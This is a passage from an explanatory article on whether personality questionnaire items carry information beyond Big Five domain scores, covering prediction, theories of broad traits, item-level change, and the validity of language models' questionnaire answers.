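Many studies ask the same people to describe both their personality and their outcomes. People who like to make a good impression may overstate both their self-discipline and their health, so the two answers will correlate even if actual self-discipline and health don't. Random error, by contrast, makes correlations smaller.

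Both effects appear in the Estonian data on life satisfaction. After the correction based on two raters, its correlation with agreeableness fell from .11 in self-ratings to .04, while its correlation with emotional stability rose from .34 to .47. Items explained 56% of the variance and domains 41% in self-ratings alone, compared with 77% and 62% after the correction, so the gap was 15 points either way. Shared bias can therefore distort the totals without explaining why items do better.

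The body mass results are safer in this respect, because trained staff weighed and measured the Estonians, and informants' answers predicted body mass about as well as self-ratings did. The American study used self-reported outcomes, so its percentages may be too high for both items and domains.

Correcting for bias with a second rater assumes that the two raters' biases are unrelated, but more than half of the Estonian informants were partners or spouses. The correction would not remove a bias that a couple shared, such as a rosy view of each other.

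### Sample size and new settings

An item model pays a price for every weight it has to estimate. With ordinary regression, k predictors and n people, the prediction error in new people is roughly

error = (1 − R²) × (1 + k / n)

where R² is the share of variance that perfect weights would explain. Suppose that five domains could explain 4% of an outcome and 50 items could explain 6%. The item model predicts better only if researchers have more than about 2,100 people to fit it on. With 240 items and the same potential gain, they need about 11,000. If the 50 items could explain 10%, about 670 people would be enough. Penalized regression lowers these numbers, but in a study of 200 people, small gains from items will usually disappear.

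Item weights from one sample may also predict poorly in another. Apart from the body mass index evidence from Mõttus and colleagues, the best test is on life satisfaction, where the weights carried over very well. The Estonian item model was about as accurate for Russian speakers and only slightly less accurate for English speakers, while the domain model's accuracy dropped from .79 to .64 in English. The typical pattern was stable, although 12 of the 69 strongest shared items had noticeably different correlations in the smaller samples. All these tests used the same or nearly the same items, and most participants were of European background.

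Moving to a different questionnaire is harder, because an item's weight can't be used if the new questionnaire lacks that item. The IPIP-NEO and the 100 Nuances pool share 69 items, and these items' correlations with body mass index were similar but far from identical in the two samples (r = .66). Any Big Five questionnaire provides domain scores, but domains with the same name may not measure the same thing. Neuroticism correlated .02 with body mass index in the NEO-PI-3 sample and .11 in the IPIP-NEO sample.

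Domain scores are usually the better choice when a study has only a few hundred participants, or when researchers want to combine results from different questionnaires. They also suit a general description of someone, before anyone has decided what to predict. But Stewart and colleagues point out that domain scores distinguish poorly between outcomes, even ones as different as longevity and environmentally friendly behavior. When a study is large and concerns one outcome, it makes sense to compare domain, facet and item models, and then refit the item model without any items that restate the outcome.

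## What do nuances imply about what a broad trait is?

A domain score can be useful whatever it measures. People who enjoy parties also tend to be talkative, cheerful and quick to take charge, and an extraversion score summarizes this pattern well. But psychologists disagree about why these characteristics go together. Extraversion helps to explain why someone talks a lot if a single trait produces all of these characteristics, but it explains little if it is only a name for habits that often occur together, because talking a lot is one of those habits.

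### Three accounts of why items go together

On the common-cause account, people have a level of extraversion whether or not anyone measures it, and that level affects their answers to every extraversion item. Mõttus (2016), in *Towards more rigorous personality trait-outcome research*, compares such a trait to a generator. John's generator runs more slowly than Jane's, so he talks less and goes to fewer parties. For a single item, this amounts to

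item = loading × trait + specific part + error

where the loading is the correlation between the item and the trait. Two items correlate only because both reflect the trait, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. Their specific parts are unrelated to each other.

In *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium* (2012), Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues give a network account of traits. They argue that the characteristics behind the items influence one another directly, rather than all stemming from one underlying cause. For example, someone who likes people goes to parties, makes friends there and has more reason to go to the next one. Extraversion emerges from many such links. Each characteristic also has causes and effects of its own, so we should expect item-specific variance under this account.

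On the summary account, a broad trait is a convenient total. Mõttus compares it to socioeconomic status, which combines education, income, occupation and housing. These go together partly because education leads to better jobs, which pay for better homes, so there is no need to assume that a hidden quantity of status produces all four. On this account, item-specific variance is part of what the trait summarizes.

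Such a total can predict very well without explaining anything. In *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, Asendorpf (2016) cites a 1959 study of psychiatric patients in which the best predictor of relapse was the thickness of a patient's file. A thick file reflects many long-standing problems, but it doesn't show which of them causes the relapse. Asendorpf thinks broad traits predict outcomes in much the same way.

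McCrae's *A more nuanced view of reliability* distinguishes between a trait as the intersection of its parts (only what they share) and a trait as their union (everything they contain). In the union view, as Mõttus describes it, the parts correlate because their causes partly overlap, but no single cause has to affect all of them.

Correlations from one sitting often can't separate these accounts. Suppose three items all correlate .30 with one another. A common cause would produce this if each item loaded .55 on it, since .55 × .55 is about .30. Direct influences between the items would produce this if each pair still correlated .23 with the third item held constant. Overlapping causes would produce this if each item depended on ten equally strong causes and shared three with each of the other two items, even if no cause affected all three items. The truth could also be a mixture. For example,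 some biological system could make people more sociable in general, while liking people and going to parties reinforce each other.

### Why nuances don't refute a common cause

The common-cause equation includes a specific part for every item and sets no limit on how stable or heritable that part can be. By McCrae's estimates, a typical NEO item has about as much specific variance as common variance. So a nuance can account for about half of an item's reliable variance while a single underlying trait accounts for the rest. McCrae saw no contradiction between nuances and underlying traits. His Five-Factor Theory treats the five domains as underlying tendencies that give rise to patterns of behavior.

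If items still correlate with one another after researchers hold the trait constant, that is evidence against a single common cause. They often do, since items in the same facet share more than their domain. But a defender of the common-cause view can explain this by adding narrower causes below the broad one. Revelle and Elleman, in another 2016 commentary, observe that the number of interpretable factors keeps growing as samples get larger, and they suspect that personality is equally complex at every level of detail. If researchers can always add another factor, correlations among items will rarely refute the view that traits are common causes. Twin researchers can also test this view by comparing models in which genes act through a shared trait with models in which they act on each part through separate pathways.

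### The proportionality test

How items relate to something outside the questionnaire is more informative. If an outcome is related to the trait but not to the specific parts of the items, then

r(item, outcome) = loading × r(trait, outcome)

In Mõttus's example, conscientiousness correlates .25 with income, and a self-discipline item loads .50 on the trait. The item should then correlate at most .125 with income. If its correlation is much higher, the link between conscientiousness and income may depend heavily on self-discipline in particular.

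Now take three items with loadings of .8, .6 and .4, and a trait that correlates .30 with some outcome.

| Item | Loading | Expected correlation with outcome | Observed correlation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .80 | .24 | .05 | −.19 |
| B | .60 | .18 | .30 | +.12 |
| C | .40 | .12 | .10 | −.02 |

Item A is the best measure of the trait, yet it barely correlates with the outcome. To keep the trait's correlation at .30, we would have to assume that everything else in item A correlates −.32 with the outcome (−.19 divided by √(1 − .80²)), which would be a strange coincidence. A simpler explanation is that the trait itself correlates only about .06 with the outcome. That would account for item A's correlation, while item C's would be slightly higher than the trait predicts and nearly all of item B's would come from its specific part.

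This is hard to see in the total score. If the items correlate with one another as their loadings imply, their sum would correlate .24 with the outcome in the expected pattern and .20 in the observed one, and few researchers would notice the difference. The difference is obvious without item B, because the sum of the other two items would correlate .22 with the outcome in the expected pattern but only .09 in the observed one. Mõttus recommends this kind of check, preferably with new items replacing the omitted ones, because shorter scales are less reliable.

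An uneven pattern doesn't prove that item B's nuance causes the outcome. The item may restate the outcome, or the outcome may affect how people answer. Ozer adds that two facets can be equally good measures of one trait but differ in how they relate to a second trait that also affects the outcome. Small departures from the expected values could also be due to chance, since each correlation has a standard error of about .10 in a sample of 100 people. The pattern in the table is so uneven that chance would be an unlikely explanation even in a sample of that size.

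With a large enough sample, by contrast, a strict test will always reject the formula, because no real trait fits it exactly, as Ozer points out. He would credit a facet instead of the trait if that facet accounted for the whole association across several large studies. This standard is sensible, but it leaves many intermediate cases undecided.

Goldberg proposes summarizing the test as a single number, the correlation between the items' loadings and their correlations with the outcome. It is 1 in the expected pattern above and −.19 in the observed one. He wants researchers to calculate it across all the items in a questionnaire, including those for other traits, which could make the index misleading. Adding twelve items unrelated to both the trait and the outcome would raise it from −.19 to .71, even though items A, B and C would be as uneven as before. The index is more useful within one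 trait, but it needs a scale with many items whose loadings differ.

### The 2016 debate

Mõttus argues in his target article that researchers should credit an outcome to a trait only after checking that the association holds across the trait's items and facets. If extraversion exists independently of any questionnaire, it shouldn't matter much which extraversion items a researcher uses. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this principle the indifference of the indicator. Passing the check doesn't establish that the trait causes the outcome. For example, the outcome might affect the trait instead.

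Some associations between a trait and an outcome depend on only a few of the trait's items. In a study of Britons aged 60 to 90, less extraverted people were frailer, but the link came entirely from two items about being active and lively, so it would be misleading to conclude that sociable people are protected from frailty. Other associations do generalize across items, at least at the facet level. For example, the links of body mass index with the assertiveness and order facets of the NEO questionnaire held across all the items of those facets. Mõttus thinks that most associations may generalize in this way, but he wants researchers to demonstrate it.

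The *European Journal of Personality* published 19 commentaries by 35 psychologists and other social scientists. Most supported looking at single items. They disagreed much more about what uneven results would mean.

Baumert, Schmitt and Blum argue that a trait can be a real cause and still fail the test. In their invented example, extraversion makes people both more sociable and more dominant. Sociability helps them find a partner, while dominance puts the relationship at risk. If extraversion has an effect of .6 on each facet, and the facets have effects of +.3 and −.3 on being married, the two paths from extraversion contribute +.18 and −.18 and cancel out. Sociability then correlates about .19 with being married and dominance about −.19, even though extraversion influences both facets.

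Mõttus replies that researchers should measure extraversion without the sociability and dominance items and see whether an association remains. In this example they would find none. That answer is right for practical purposes, because making people more extraverted wouldn't change how many of them are married, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know how extraversion works. Baumert and colleagues would separate the part of each facet that extraversion produces from the part that is unique to that facet. That wouldn't help here either, because the part that extraversion produces is the same in both facets and its overall correlation with marriage is zero.

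Their other, better proposal is that researchers define a trait without referring to the behavior it is supposed to explain, and then manipulate it. Hans Eysenck, for instance, attributed extraversion to how strongly a system in the brainstem responds to stimulation. If he was right, a stimulant should briefly make people less extraverted, so they would talk less, spend less time with others and give fewer orders. A change in all of these at once would be much stronger evidence of a common cause than any pattern of correlations.

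The sociologist Jeremy Freese objects that the demand for a trait's parts to have the same effect can be repeated at each lower level. If a trait can't be a cause because its facets have different effects, a facet can't be one if its nuances have different effects, and a nuance may have parts of its own. Applied strictly, this demand would indefinitely postpone all causal claims about personality. Freese prefers to read a claim about extraversion as leaving open which parts are responsible, and to treat an effect at one level as a reason to look more closely at the next. This seems logically right, but it makes a claim such as "extraversion protects against frailty" much weaker than most readers would take it to be.

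Ones, Wiernik and colleagues think that error explains most uneven results. They combined earlier estimates to divide up the variance of a typical item about striving for achievement, as rated by someone else. They attribute 66% of the variance to random error, 20% to biases of the individual rater, and only 3% to all traits together. But random error lowers an item's loading and its correlation with the outcome by about the same proportion, so the proportionality test already accounts for it, and random error can't systematically push an item above its expected value. They attribute another 4% to item-specific variance, slightly more than to the traits. They classify this variance as a measurement artifact, while McCrae would call at least some of it a nuance.

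Clark, Durbin and Hicks point out that the Big Five come from differences between people, and that the same five factors often don't appear when researchers follow one person's behavior over time. For example, talkative people may also be assertive on average, yet a given person may be no more assertive than usual on talkative days. Item correlations can't solve this problem. On their view, conscientiousness describes how a careful proofreader differs from other people, but it isn't something inside the proofreader that causes the careful reading.

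If items were interchangeable, different questionnaires for the same domain should also measure nearly the same thing. Poropat calculates that questionnaires designed for the five domains share 56% of their reliable variance, compared with 80% to 100% for intelligence tests. Across a wider range of scales that researchers use for the Big Five, the figure is 35%. The genetic evidence is more favorable to broad traits. Schwaba and colleagues found an average genetic correlation of .89 between questionnaires, which corresponds to 79% shared variance. So the genetic influences on two questionnaires seem to overlap more than the scores do, although this doesn't show that those influences act through a single cause.

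### The case for broad traits

The five domain scores predict most of what a whole questionnaire can. They explained about four-fifths as much variance as the individual items did in the American data on 53 outcomes, and about three-quarters as much in the British data. A few highly predictive items within the domain scores accounted for part of this, but the domains still predicted fairly well without them.

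The links between broad traits and outcomes also recur across studies. A 2007 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues, which Mõttus cites, found that emotionally stable, agreeable and conscientious people tend to have more successful careers, divorce less and live longer. A link that depended on one oddly chosen item should appear only with questionnaires that contain such an item, so a link that recurs with several different questionnaires has passed a rough version of Mõttus's test. The test is rough because questionnaires often contain similar items, and an average over many studies can hide differences between them.

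Weston and Jackson fear that without broad traits the field would return to the confusion that preceded the Big Five, when researchers used one name for different characteristics and different names for the same one. They also see no natural level at which a causal explanation should stop. Facets of the same trait probably share some brain systems, so explanations based on impulse control and on conscientiousness may partly refer to the same biology. A plain correlation between a facet and an outcome also doesn't show that the facet's own content is responsible, because every facet score partly reflects the broad trait.

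Bifactor models deal with that last problem by giving each item one loading on the broad trait and another on an independent facet factor. According to Ones and colleagues, studies that use these models to predict work and academic results usually find that the broad factor predicts better than the facet factors, though some facets predict in the opposite direction from their broad trait. This is good evidence that the shared part of the items matters for those outcomes. It doesn't show what that shared part is, because a bifactor model can fit well even if the items influence one another directly.

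The best argument for a biological common cause comes from Wilt, Condon and colleagues (2012), in *Fundamental Questions in Personality*, a reply to Cramer and colleagues. They agree that statistical factors aren't real things in themselves, but argue that genes don't act directly on questionnaire items either. Genes affect how biological systems develop, and one such system could influence feelings, behavior and thoughts together. Wilt and colleagues cite regular patterns of behavior in young children and animals, which are hard to attribute to adult habits such as going to parties. They concede that the exact mechanisms are unknown. They also complained that network models were attractive drawings that nobody could yet test quantitatively, though methods for analyzing personality networks have developed since.

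A total can be a cause even if it is only the sum of its parts. Van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom give the example of the number of people on a train, which is the number of men plus the number of women. The total determines how long it takes to find a seat, and once we know it, knowing the number of women doesn't help us predict that time. The number of women does matter for predicting how many high heels are on the train. A personality trait could work like the passenger total if its parts can substitute for one another. Obesity, for instance, might depend on how many bad eating habits someone has, no matter which ones.

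The proportionality test can show whether an outcome is associated with the whole trait or only with some of its parts, but not why the parts go together. Items would relate evenly to the outcome if they shared a common cause, but also if the trait were a total whose parts all counted about equally.

### Different levels for different purposes

Four years later, Mõttus and fifteen co-authors, including several participants in the debate, published the position paper *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research* (Mõttus, Wood and colleagues, 2020). They argue that the right level of detail depends on what researchers are trying to do, though according to the paper's opening note, not all of them accept all of its arguments.

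For description, they recommend publishing results for single items as well as for broad traits, because readers can summarize detailed results but can't recover the details from a summary. For prediction, they care about accuracy in new people and see no reason to prefer a simple or intuitive model.

They are most skeptical about explaining broad traits. Two people can arrive at the same conscientiousness score through different combinations of habits, goals and experiences, so differences in the score may have no separate causes that anyone could identify or change. The best explanation might then be a narrative that draws many findings together. They expect researchers to have more success explaining specific behavior in specific situations, though even there the causes may differ from person to person.

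They accept that broad traits are useful summaries, but they find little evidence that the Big Five or the six HEXACO domains are especially good units for explaining behavior. No level of the hierarchy is automatically the right one. Researchers should go into more detail until the parts of a trait all relate to the outcome in the same way. By this rule, the right unit could be conscientiousness for one outcome and a single habit for another.

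The rule answers Freese's objection in practice, because it gives researchers a reason to stop before they reach the smallest conceivable part. But if a facet's items relate differently to an outcome, researchers stop at single items only because the questionnaire contains nothing narrower. An item about being "active", for example, may still combine exercising with having a full calendar.

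## Can one characteristic change while the broad trait score stays put?

A broad trait score is a total, so a large change in one of its parts can leave the score almost unchanged. How often this happens in people is harder to establish. Age comparisons and a coaching trial suggest that narrow characteristics often change separately, but most of the evidence is self-reported.

### The arithmetic of a total score

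Suppose a scale has k items, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average correlation of r with the others. The standard deviation of the total is

√(k + k(k − 1)·r)

With ten items and an average correlation of .25, the standard deviation of the total is 5.7 item standard deviations. If everyone's answer to one item rises by one standard deviation, about one point on a five-point scale, the total rises by 1 / 5.7 = 0.18 of its own standard deviation. In a 48-item domain with an average correlation of .15, as in the earlier genetic example, the same change moves the total by only 0.05 standard deviations. An average person would move from the 50th to the 84th percentile on the item, but only to the 52nd on the domain.

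If the items share a common cause, a change in that cause should move each item in proportion to its loading. In the ten-item scale, loadings of .50 would produce the correlations of .25, so a rise of 0.2 in the common cause would raise each item by 0.1. The table compares some possible changes, in standard deviations.

| What changes in the ten-item scale | Largest change in any item | Change in the total |
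|---|---|---|
| One item rises by 1 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| One item rises by 1, another falls by 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The common cause rises by 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| The common cause rises by 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

From the total alone, a researcher can't tell whether one habit has changed dramatically or ten have changed slightly.

Small changes in a total are also hard to detect. A study needs about 6,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups. It needs fewer than 50 per group to detect a difference of one standard deviation in an item, even after correcting for tests of all 240 NEO items. A study that finds no change in a domain may therefore have missed a large change in one nuance.

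### Age differences between items of the same facet

By the logic of the proportionality test, if a facet is a single trait that rises or falls with age, the average answers to its items should change in proportion to the items' loadings. Mõttus, Realo and colleagues tested this in *Within-Trait Heterogeneity in Age Group Differences in Personality Domains and Facets* (2015), using NEO-PI-3 answers from 2,711 Estonians aged 18 to 91. They divided the sample into 12 age groups and fitted a model in which the average answer to an item could differ between groups only because the facet's average did, a condition called strong measurement invariance.

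None of the 30 facets met the criterion. When Mõttus and colleagues randomly shuffled people's ages, all 30 did, so the criterion wasn't simply too strict. Twelve facets still failed a more lenient criterion.

Scores on the achievement striving facet barely differed with age, even though answers to some of its items did. Older people were more likely to call themselves workaholics, but also more likely to call themselves easy-going and not driven to get ahead. The workaholic item and the reverse-scored easy-going item had the same average in the youngest group but were 2.1 standard deviations apart at around age 70. Similarly, older people had slightly lower depression scores, although they blamed themselves more and had a lower opinion of themselves.

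Mõttus and colleagues also adjusted each item for its facet score. Of the 240 residuals, 110 (46%) still correlated with age, with an average absolute correlation of .13. In nearly every facet with such correlations, some were positive and others negative. This mixture is less informative because the method itself tends to produce it. Each facet score included the item being adjusted, so a weighted sum of the facet's residuals is always zero, and if one residual rises with age, another has to fall.

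Raw answers don't have this problem. In Mõttus and Rozgonjuk (2019), *Development is in the details*, 15 of the 30 facets had some items whose raw scores rose significantly with age and others whose scores fell. The data came from 24,000 people aged 18 to 50 who took the 300-item IPIP-NEO online. Within the assertiveness facet, for example, older people were more likely to take charge but less likely to try to influence others.

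The failures of invariance were much smaller in this study. Only 16 facets failed on one index of fit, and none on another. The narrower age range may be one reason. The NEO-PI-3 finding that no facet is comparable across ages therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every questionnaire.

Mõttus and Rozgonjuk then tested how well the answers predict age in new people. Predicted and actual age correlated at .28 when the predictions used domains, .44 when they used facets and .65 when they used items. These correlations correspond to 8%, 19% and 42% of the variance in age, so the domain scores left out most of the information about age in the answers. Residuals also reached .65, but as with life outcomes, a model that combines residuals can largely reconstruct the broad traits.

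Some items mention things that go with being young, such as loud music or bungee jumping. Leaving out the three facets with the most such content lowered the correlation for items only slightly, from .65 to .61. Items also did better than domains among people aged 18 to 20 (.21 compared with .08), whose circumstances differ much less.

The HEXACO results are similar. Henry and colleagues cite an earlier study in which HEXACO items predicted age about twice as accurately as domains and 39% more accurately than facets. In their own data, 47% of the item residuals were related to age. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for values in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, where single items predicted the age of 80,814 people better than broader value scores did.

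All of these studies compared people of different ages at one time, so they don't show that anyone changed. A 70-year-old Estonian in such a study grew up in different circumstances from a 20-year-old, and may have given the same answers at 20 as at 70. The results do show that whatever separates the generations affects items of one facet differently, which counts against treating the facet as a single unit.

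### Change observed over time

Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, have mostly looked at facets. Mõttus and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 92 samples in which one part of extraversion, social vitality (which includes sociability), declined slightly over adulthood, while another, social dominance, rose until middle age and then leveled off. In a much smaller study of 125 women, rumination and depression declined but anxiety and irritability did not.

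Trials of deliberate personality change are more informative, because researchers know what the participants were trying to change. In one three-month trial, each participant chose a Big Five domain to raise or lower, and a chatbot in a smartphone app gave them daily information, exercises and encouragement. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the facets and items of the BFI-2 for the three most popular goals. The table shows changes in self-ratings, in standard deviations. The starting gap is the initial difference from participants who had chosen other domains.

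| Goal | Facet | Starting gap | Change after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise extraversion (110 people) | Sociability | −1.11 | +0.89 |
| | Assertiveness | −0.40 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| | Energy level | −0.40 | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Raise conscientiousness (140) | Organization | −0.97 | +0.42 |
| | Productiveness | −1.23 | +0.64 |
| | Responsibility | −1.14 | −0.09 (not significant) |
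| Lower neuroticism (168) | Anxiety | +1.20 | −0.57 |
| | Depression | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| | Emotional volatility | +1.20 | −0.36 |

Neuroticism fell fairly broadly across all three of its facets, while the change in extraversion was mostly confined to sociability. The three extraversion changes average 0.40, but none of them was close to that.

In four facets, some items also changed more than others. People trying to become more extraverted agreed more that they had an assertive personality, but their answers to the other three assertiveness items stayed about the same. People working on conscientiousness described themselves as more dependable, but didn't improve on the rest of the responsibility facet. These two cases come closest to one characteristic changing while its broader score stays put. In the depression facet, people became more optimistic after setbacks and more comfortable with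 themselves, but didn't report feeling sad or depressed less often. Someone who saw only the facet score would probably conclude that they had become less sad.

Two of the four uneven facets, anxiety and assertiveness, only just exceeded the cutoff, so a slightly higher cutoff would have excluded them. In an earlier version of the analysis with the same title, Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2021) found uneven items only in responsibility and concluded that the coaching changed whole domains "with only some exceptions". The published version emphasizes the differences. The large gap between sociability and the other extraversion facets appears in both versions.

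Chance could explain some of this gap. People may sign up when they feel unusually unsociable, and would then score closer to average three months later even without coaching. The extraversion group started furthest from the others on sociability, so sociability should show this effect most. But responsibility also had a large starting gap and didn't improve. People on a waiting list didn't shift toward their goals either, although researchers followed them for only four weeks and measured only broad traits.

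Friends, relatives and partners saw much less change. Across nine facets at two later dates, they reported only one significant change, an increase in assertiveness three months after the coaching ended. One significant result in 18 comparisons is about what chance would produce. There were fewer observers than participants, and they answered a shorter questionnaire. They had also often known the participants for years and may have been slow to revise their opinions. Still, the uneven changes could partly be changes in how participants saw themselves. The analysis also included only the 36% of participants who completed the second questionnaire, and they were somewhat more conscientious than those who dropped out.

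The trial doesn't show whether people changed the specific characteristic they wanted to change, because they chose a whole domain and nobody asked which part of it mattered to them. Olaru and colleagues suspect that many in the extraversion group, who were mostly single men, mainly wanted to meet people. In another study they cite, people who were asked to pick a few BFI-2 facets as goals preferred sociability to assertiveness and energy.

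An earlier two-week trial did let people choose a facet. It coached them by text message in either self-discipline or openness to action, meaning a willingness to try new activities. Each group changed more on the facet it had chosen, and the changes were still there six weeks later. This shows that coaching in self-discipline doesn't raise all desirable traits equally. But because the two facets belong to different domains, the result doesn't show whether self-discipline rose without the rest of conscientiousness.

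Coaching can also have narrow side effects. People who chose to work on domains other than neuroticism became more comfortable with themselves too, which is measured by an item in neuroticism's depression facet. Olaru and colleagues think the exercises improved self-acceptance whatever the goal.

### Why correlations between people don't show what changes together

Questionnaire scales group items that correlate across people, but a person's answer to one item can change without the others changing. In a small example of this, three people rate how hard they work and how much they want to get ahead, once at 30 and again at 60.

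| Person | Works hard | Wants to get ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 4 |
| B | 3 → 4 | 3 → 2 | 6 → 6 |
| C | 4 → 5 | 4 → 3 | 8 → 8 |

At both ages, the two items correlate perfectly, because whoever works harder than the others also wants to get ahead more. Yet all three people have become more hard-working and less ambitious, and their totals haven't changed. Adding the same amount to everyone's answer to an item doesn't change its correlations, so correlations can't show this kind of change.

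In the coaching trial, too, the loadings in the self-ratings stayed much the same while the facet averages moved by different amounts. Domain loadings are also stable across age, according to *Structural and inter-individual differentiation in personality traits across the adult lifespan*, which used three large samples aged 16 to 90. Loadings are less stable for facets. In the Estonian study, 17 of the 30 facets had items whose loadings differed between age groups.

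Mental abilities are the best-known case of related characteristics changing separately. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and these correlations are generally stronger than those between items of a personality facet. But processing speed starts to decline in early adulthood, while verbal knowledge peaks much later. Olaru and colleagues also describe a study in which practice improved scores on several reasoning tests, in a pattern that a rise in general intelligence couldn't explain.

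A correlation across people can even have the opposite sign from the relationship within one person. People who exercise a lot tend to have a lower resting heart rate than people who don't, but anyone's heart rate rises during exercise. The difference between people mostly reflects lasting differences in fitness, while the rise within a person reflects the immediate effect of exercise. Clark, Durbin and Hicks describe a less extreme mismatch of this kind for the Big Five.

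Whether other characteristics change along with one depends on how the change came about. Anything that alters a common cause should change all the items that reflect it, while practicing one behavior may change only that behavior. If characteristics influence one another directly, as in the network account, a change in one should gradually spread to others. There was little sign of this in the coaching trial. Three months after the coaching ended, sociability was one standard deviation above its starting level, while assertiveness and energy were only 0.15 and 0.17 standard deviations above theirs. Three months may be too short for new friendships to make someone more assertive, and the group was too small to rule out modest spreading.

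Group averages also don't show how any one person changed. If half the participants had become more assertive and half less, the average change would still be close to zero. Two answers from the same person aren't enough to show whether that person changed, because single items are too noisy. With a typical retest reliability of .65, about a quarter of people would give answers at least one standard deviation apart even if nobody had changed. Researchers need many repeated answers from one person to find out which of that person's characteristics change together.

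## What do a language model's answers to single items show?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A prompt is the text someone gives it, such as a questionnaire item with instructions for answering. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how the model responds. A model can answer the same item hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers, so researchers can easily collect repeated answers, which are hard to get from people. It is much harder to tell whether those answers contain anything like the specific variance found in people. So far, they seem to depend heavily on how models respond to questionnaires, and they predict behavior poorly.

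### Answers to reverse-worded items

Someone who claims to be an extravert should deny being an introvert. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave 50 Big Five items to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. After rescoring the reversed items, they subtracted each model's average on those items from its average on the ordinary ones. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one that strongly agrees with everything gets 4. The average for about a million people was close to 0, but GPT-4 got 0.6 and the other two models got 1.5.

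Sühr and colleagues also checked whether the items of the BFI-2 fall into five groups, as they do in people. This check requires respondents who differ, but a model without further instructions gave the same answer to most items every time, so they had each model play 100 invented characters. None of the models reproduced the five groups, even though the average alpha was between .70 and .94. These results mostly concern how older models portray characters, and the models themselves may differ from one another in other ways.

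Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated each of 56 models as one respondent to the 300-item IPIP-NEO. For each domain, they averaged each model's answers to the ordinary items and the reversed items separately, without rescoring the reversed ones. If models differ in neuroticism, those that agree more with items about worrying should agree less with items about staying calm. If models instead differ in how readily they choose high numbers, the two averages should rise together. Across the five domains, the two averages correlated between −.69 and −.82 in 20,993 people, but between +.61 and +.81 in the models.

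From this correlation, ρ, Meyer and colleagues calculated how much of the systematic difference between respondents comes from response bias instead of the trait:

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, this gives (1 + .68) / 2 = 84% in models and (1 − .82) / 2 = 9% in people. The share for models was between 81% and 90% in every domain.

A high share could partly mean that models differ little in the trait, for example because developers train them toward similar personalities. But the bias itself is also large. Across personality and risk questionnaires, it was about two and a half times as large in ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, as in the average human profile, and about five times as large in open models, whose weights anyone can download.

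Response bias also makes alpha misleading. Across 29 scales and tasks, the average correlation between a scale's items depended almost entirely on how many of them were reversed (r = −.95). Scales with few or no reversed items had alphas up to .96, while the items of balanced scales hardly correlated.

Acquiescence would be a serious problem for the residual method. Suppose a model answers every item one point too high. On a balanced scale, the trait score is still right, but each ordinary item is about one point higher than that score predicts and each reversed item, once rescored, is about one point lower. These residuals would recur each time the model answered the questionnaire, so they would look like nuances. Controlling for acquiescence barely changed the heritability of residuals in the German twins, but in models it could remove much of what seems specific to an item.

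Other tendencies depend on what an item says but still cut across traits. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores. Models at one end agreed more with statements about feelings and inner life, and less with socially desirable ones. A model that avoids claiming feelings might reject an item about feeling tense but accept another neuroticism item that mentions no feelings. Its answers to the two items would differ reliably, but the difference wouldn't be a nuance of neuroticism. This interpretation of the dimension is only partial, since six item properties, including inner-life content and desirability, together explained just 22% of the variance in how items related to it.

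### Recognizing what an item measures

Most personality items make it fairly obvious what they measure. A model trained on text about the Big Five can link "has a forgiving nature" to agreeableness, and then answer every agreeableness item as an agreeable assistant would. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*.

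The models first judged whether a given item measures a given trait. On four standard questionnaires about personality and values, their average F1 score (1 means no missed or false matches) was between .69 and .83. They scored only .09 on realistic user requests paired with possible replies, although human ratings had linked those replies to the same traits and values.

Song and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in a model's item scores depends on which trait the items belong to. For the BFI-44, an older Big Five questionnaire, the average was 49%, compared with about 9% expected by chance. They then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a statement about keeping a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The average fell to 24%, and the share dropped in all eight models. For a 40-item values questionnaire,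 the average fell only from 53% to 43%, and the share dropped in just five of the eight models.

The rewriting didn't hide the traits completely. The models' F1 score for recognizing them fell from .85 to .68 for the BFI-44 and from .70 to .63 for the values questionnaire. Consistency also fell more for the BFI-44, which supports the explanation. But the rewriting also made some items narrower. A talkative person doesn't necessarily outlast everyone else in a conversation, for example, so people might answer the new items less consistently too. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the drop in consistency comes from narrower content.

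A comparison of four models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions, also points to recognition. Instruction tuning raised the share from 42% to 61% for the original values items but left it at 45% for the rewritten ones. The BFI-44 showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

The consistency also disappeared in Song and colleagues' analysis of the realistic requests. They calculated how likely each model was to produce each prepared reply, and the probabilities of replies linked to the same trait were no more alike than those of random replies. When scored by how much people identified with them, the same replies did group by value. Long replies are less probable than short ones regardless of content, which may have hidden some structure in the models' scores. The models' overall profiles still differed from their questionnaire profiles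 after a correction for length.

If a model recognizes the trait behind each item, its answers may look more unified than its behavior is. It might rate itself as forgiving, trusting and cooperative because all three suggest agreeableness, even if it is forgiving in conversations but not especially trusting. Recognition would then inflate the variance the items share and hide nuances in the model's behavior.

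Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave reworded questionnaires to people and models. The models' answers were highly sensitive to phrasing, and their scores varied more on retests than people's did. If a tendency appears in only one phrasing of an item, it is probably not a nuance.

### Self-ratings and behavior

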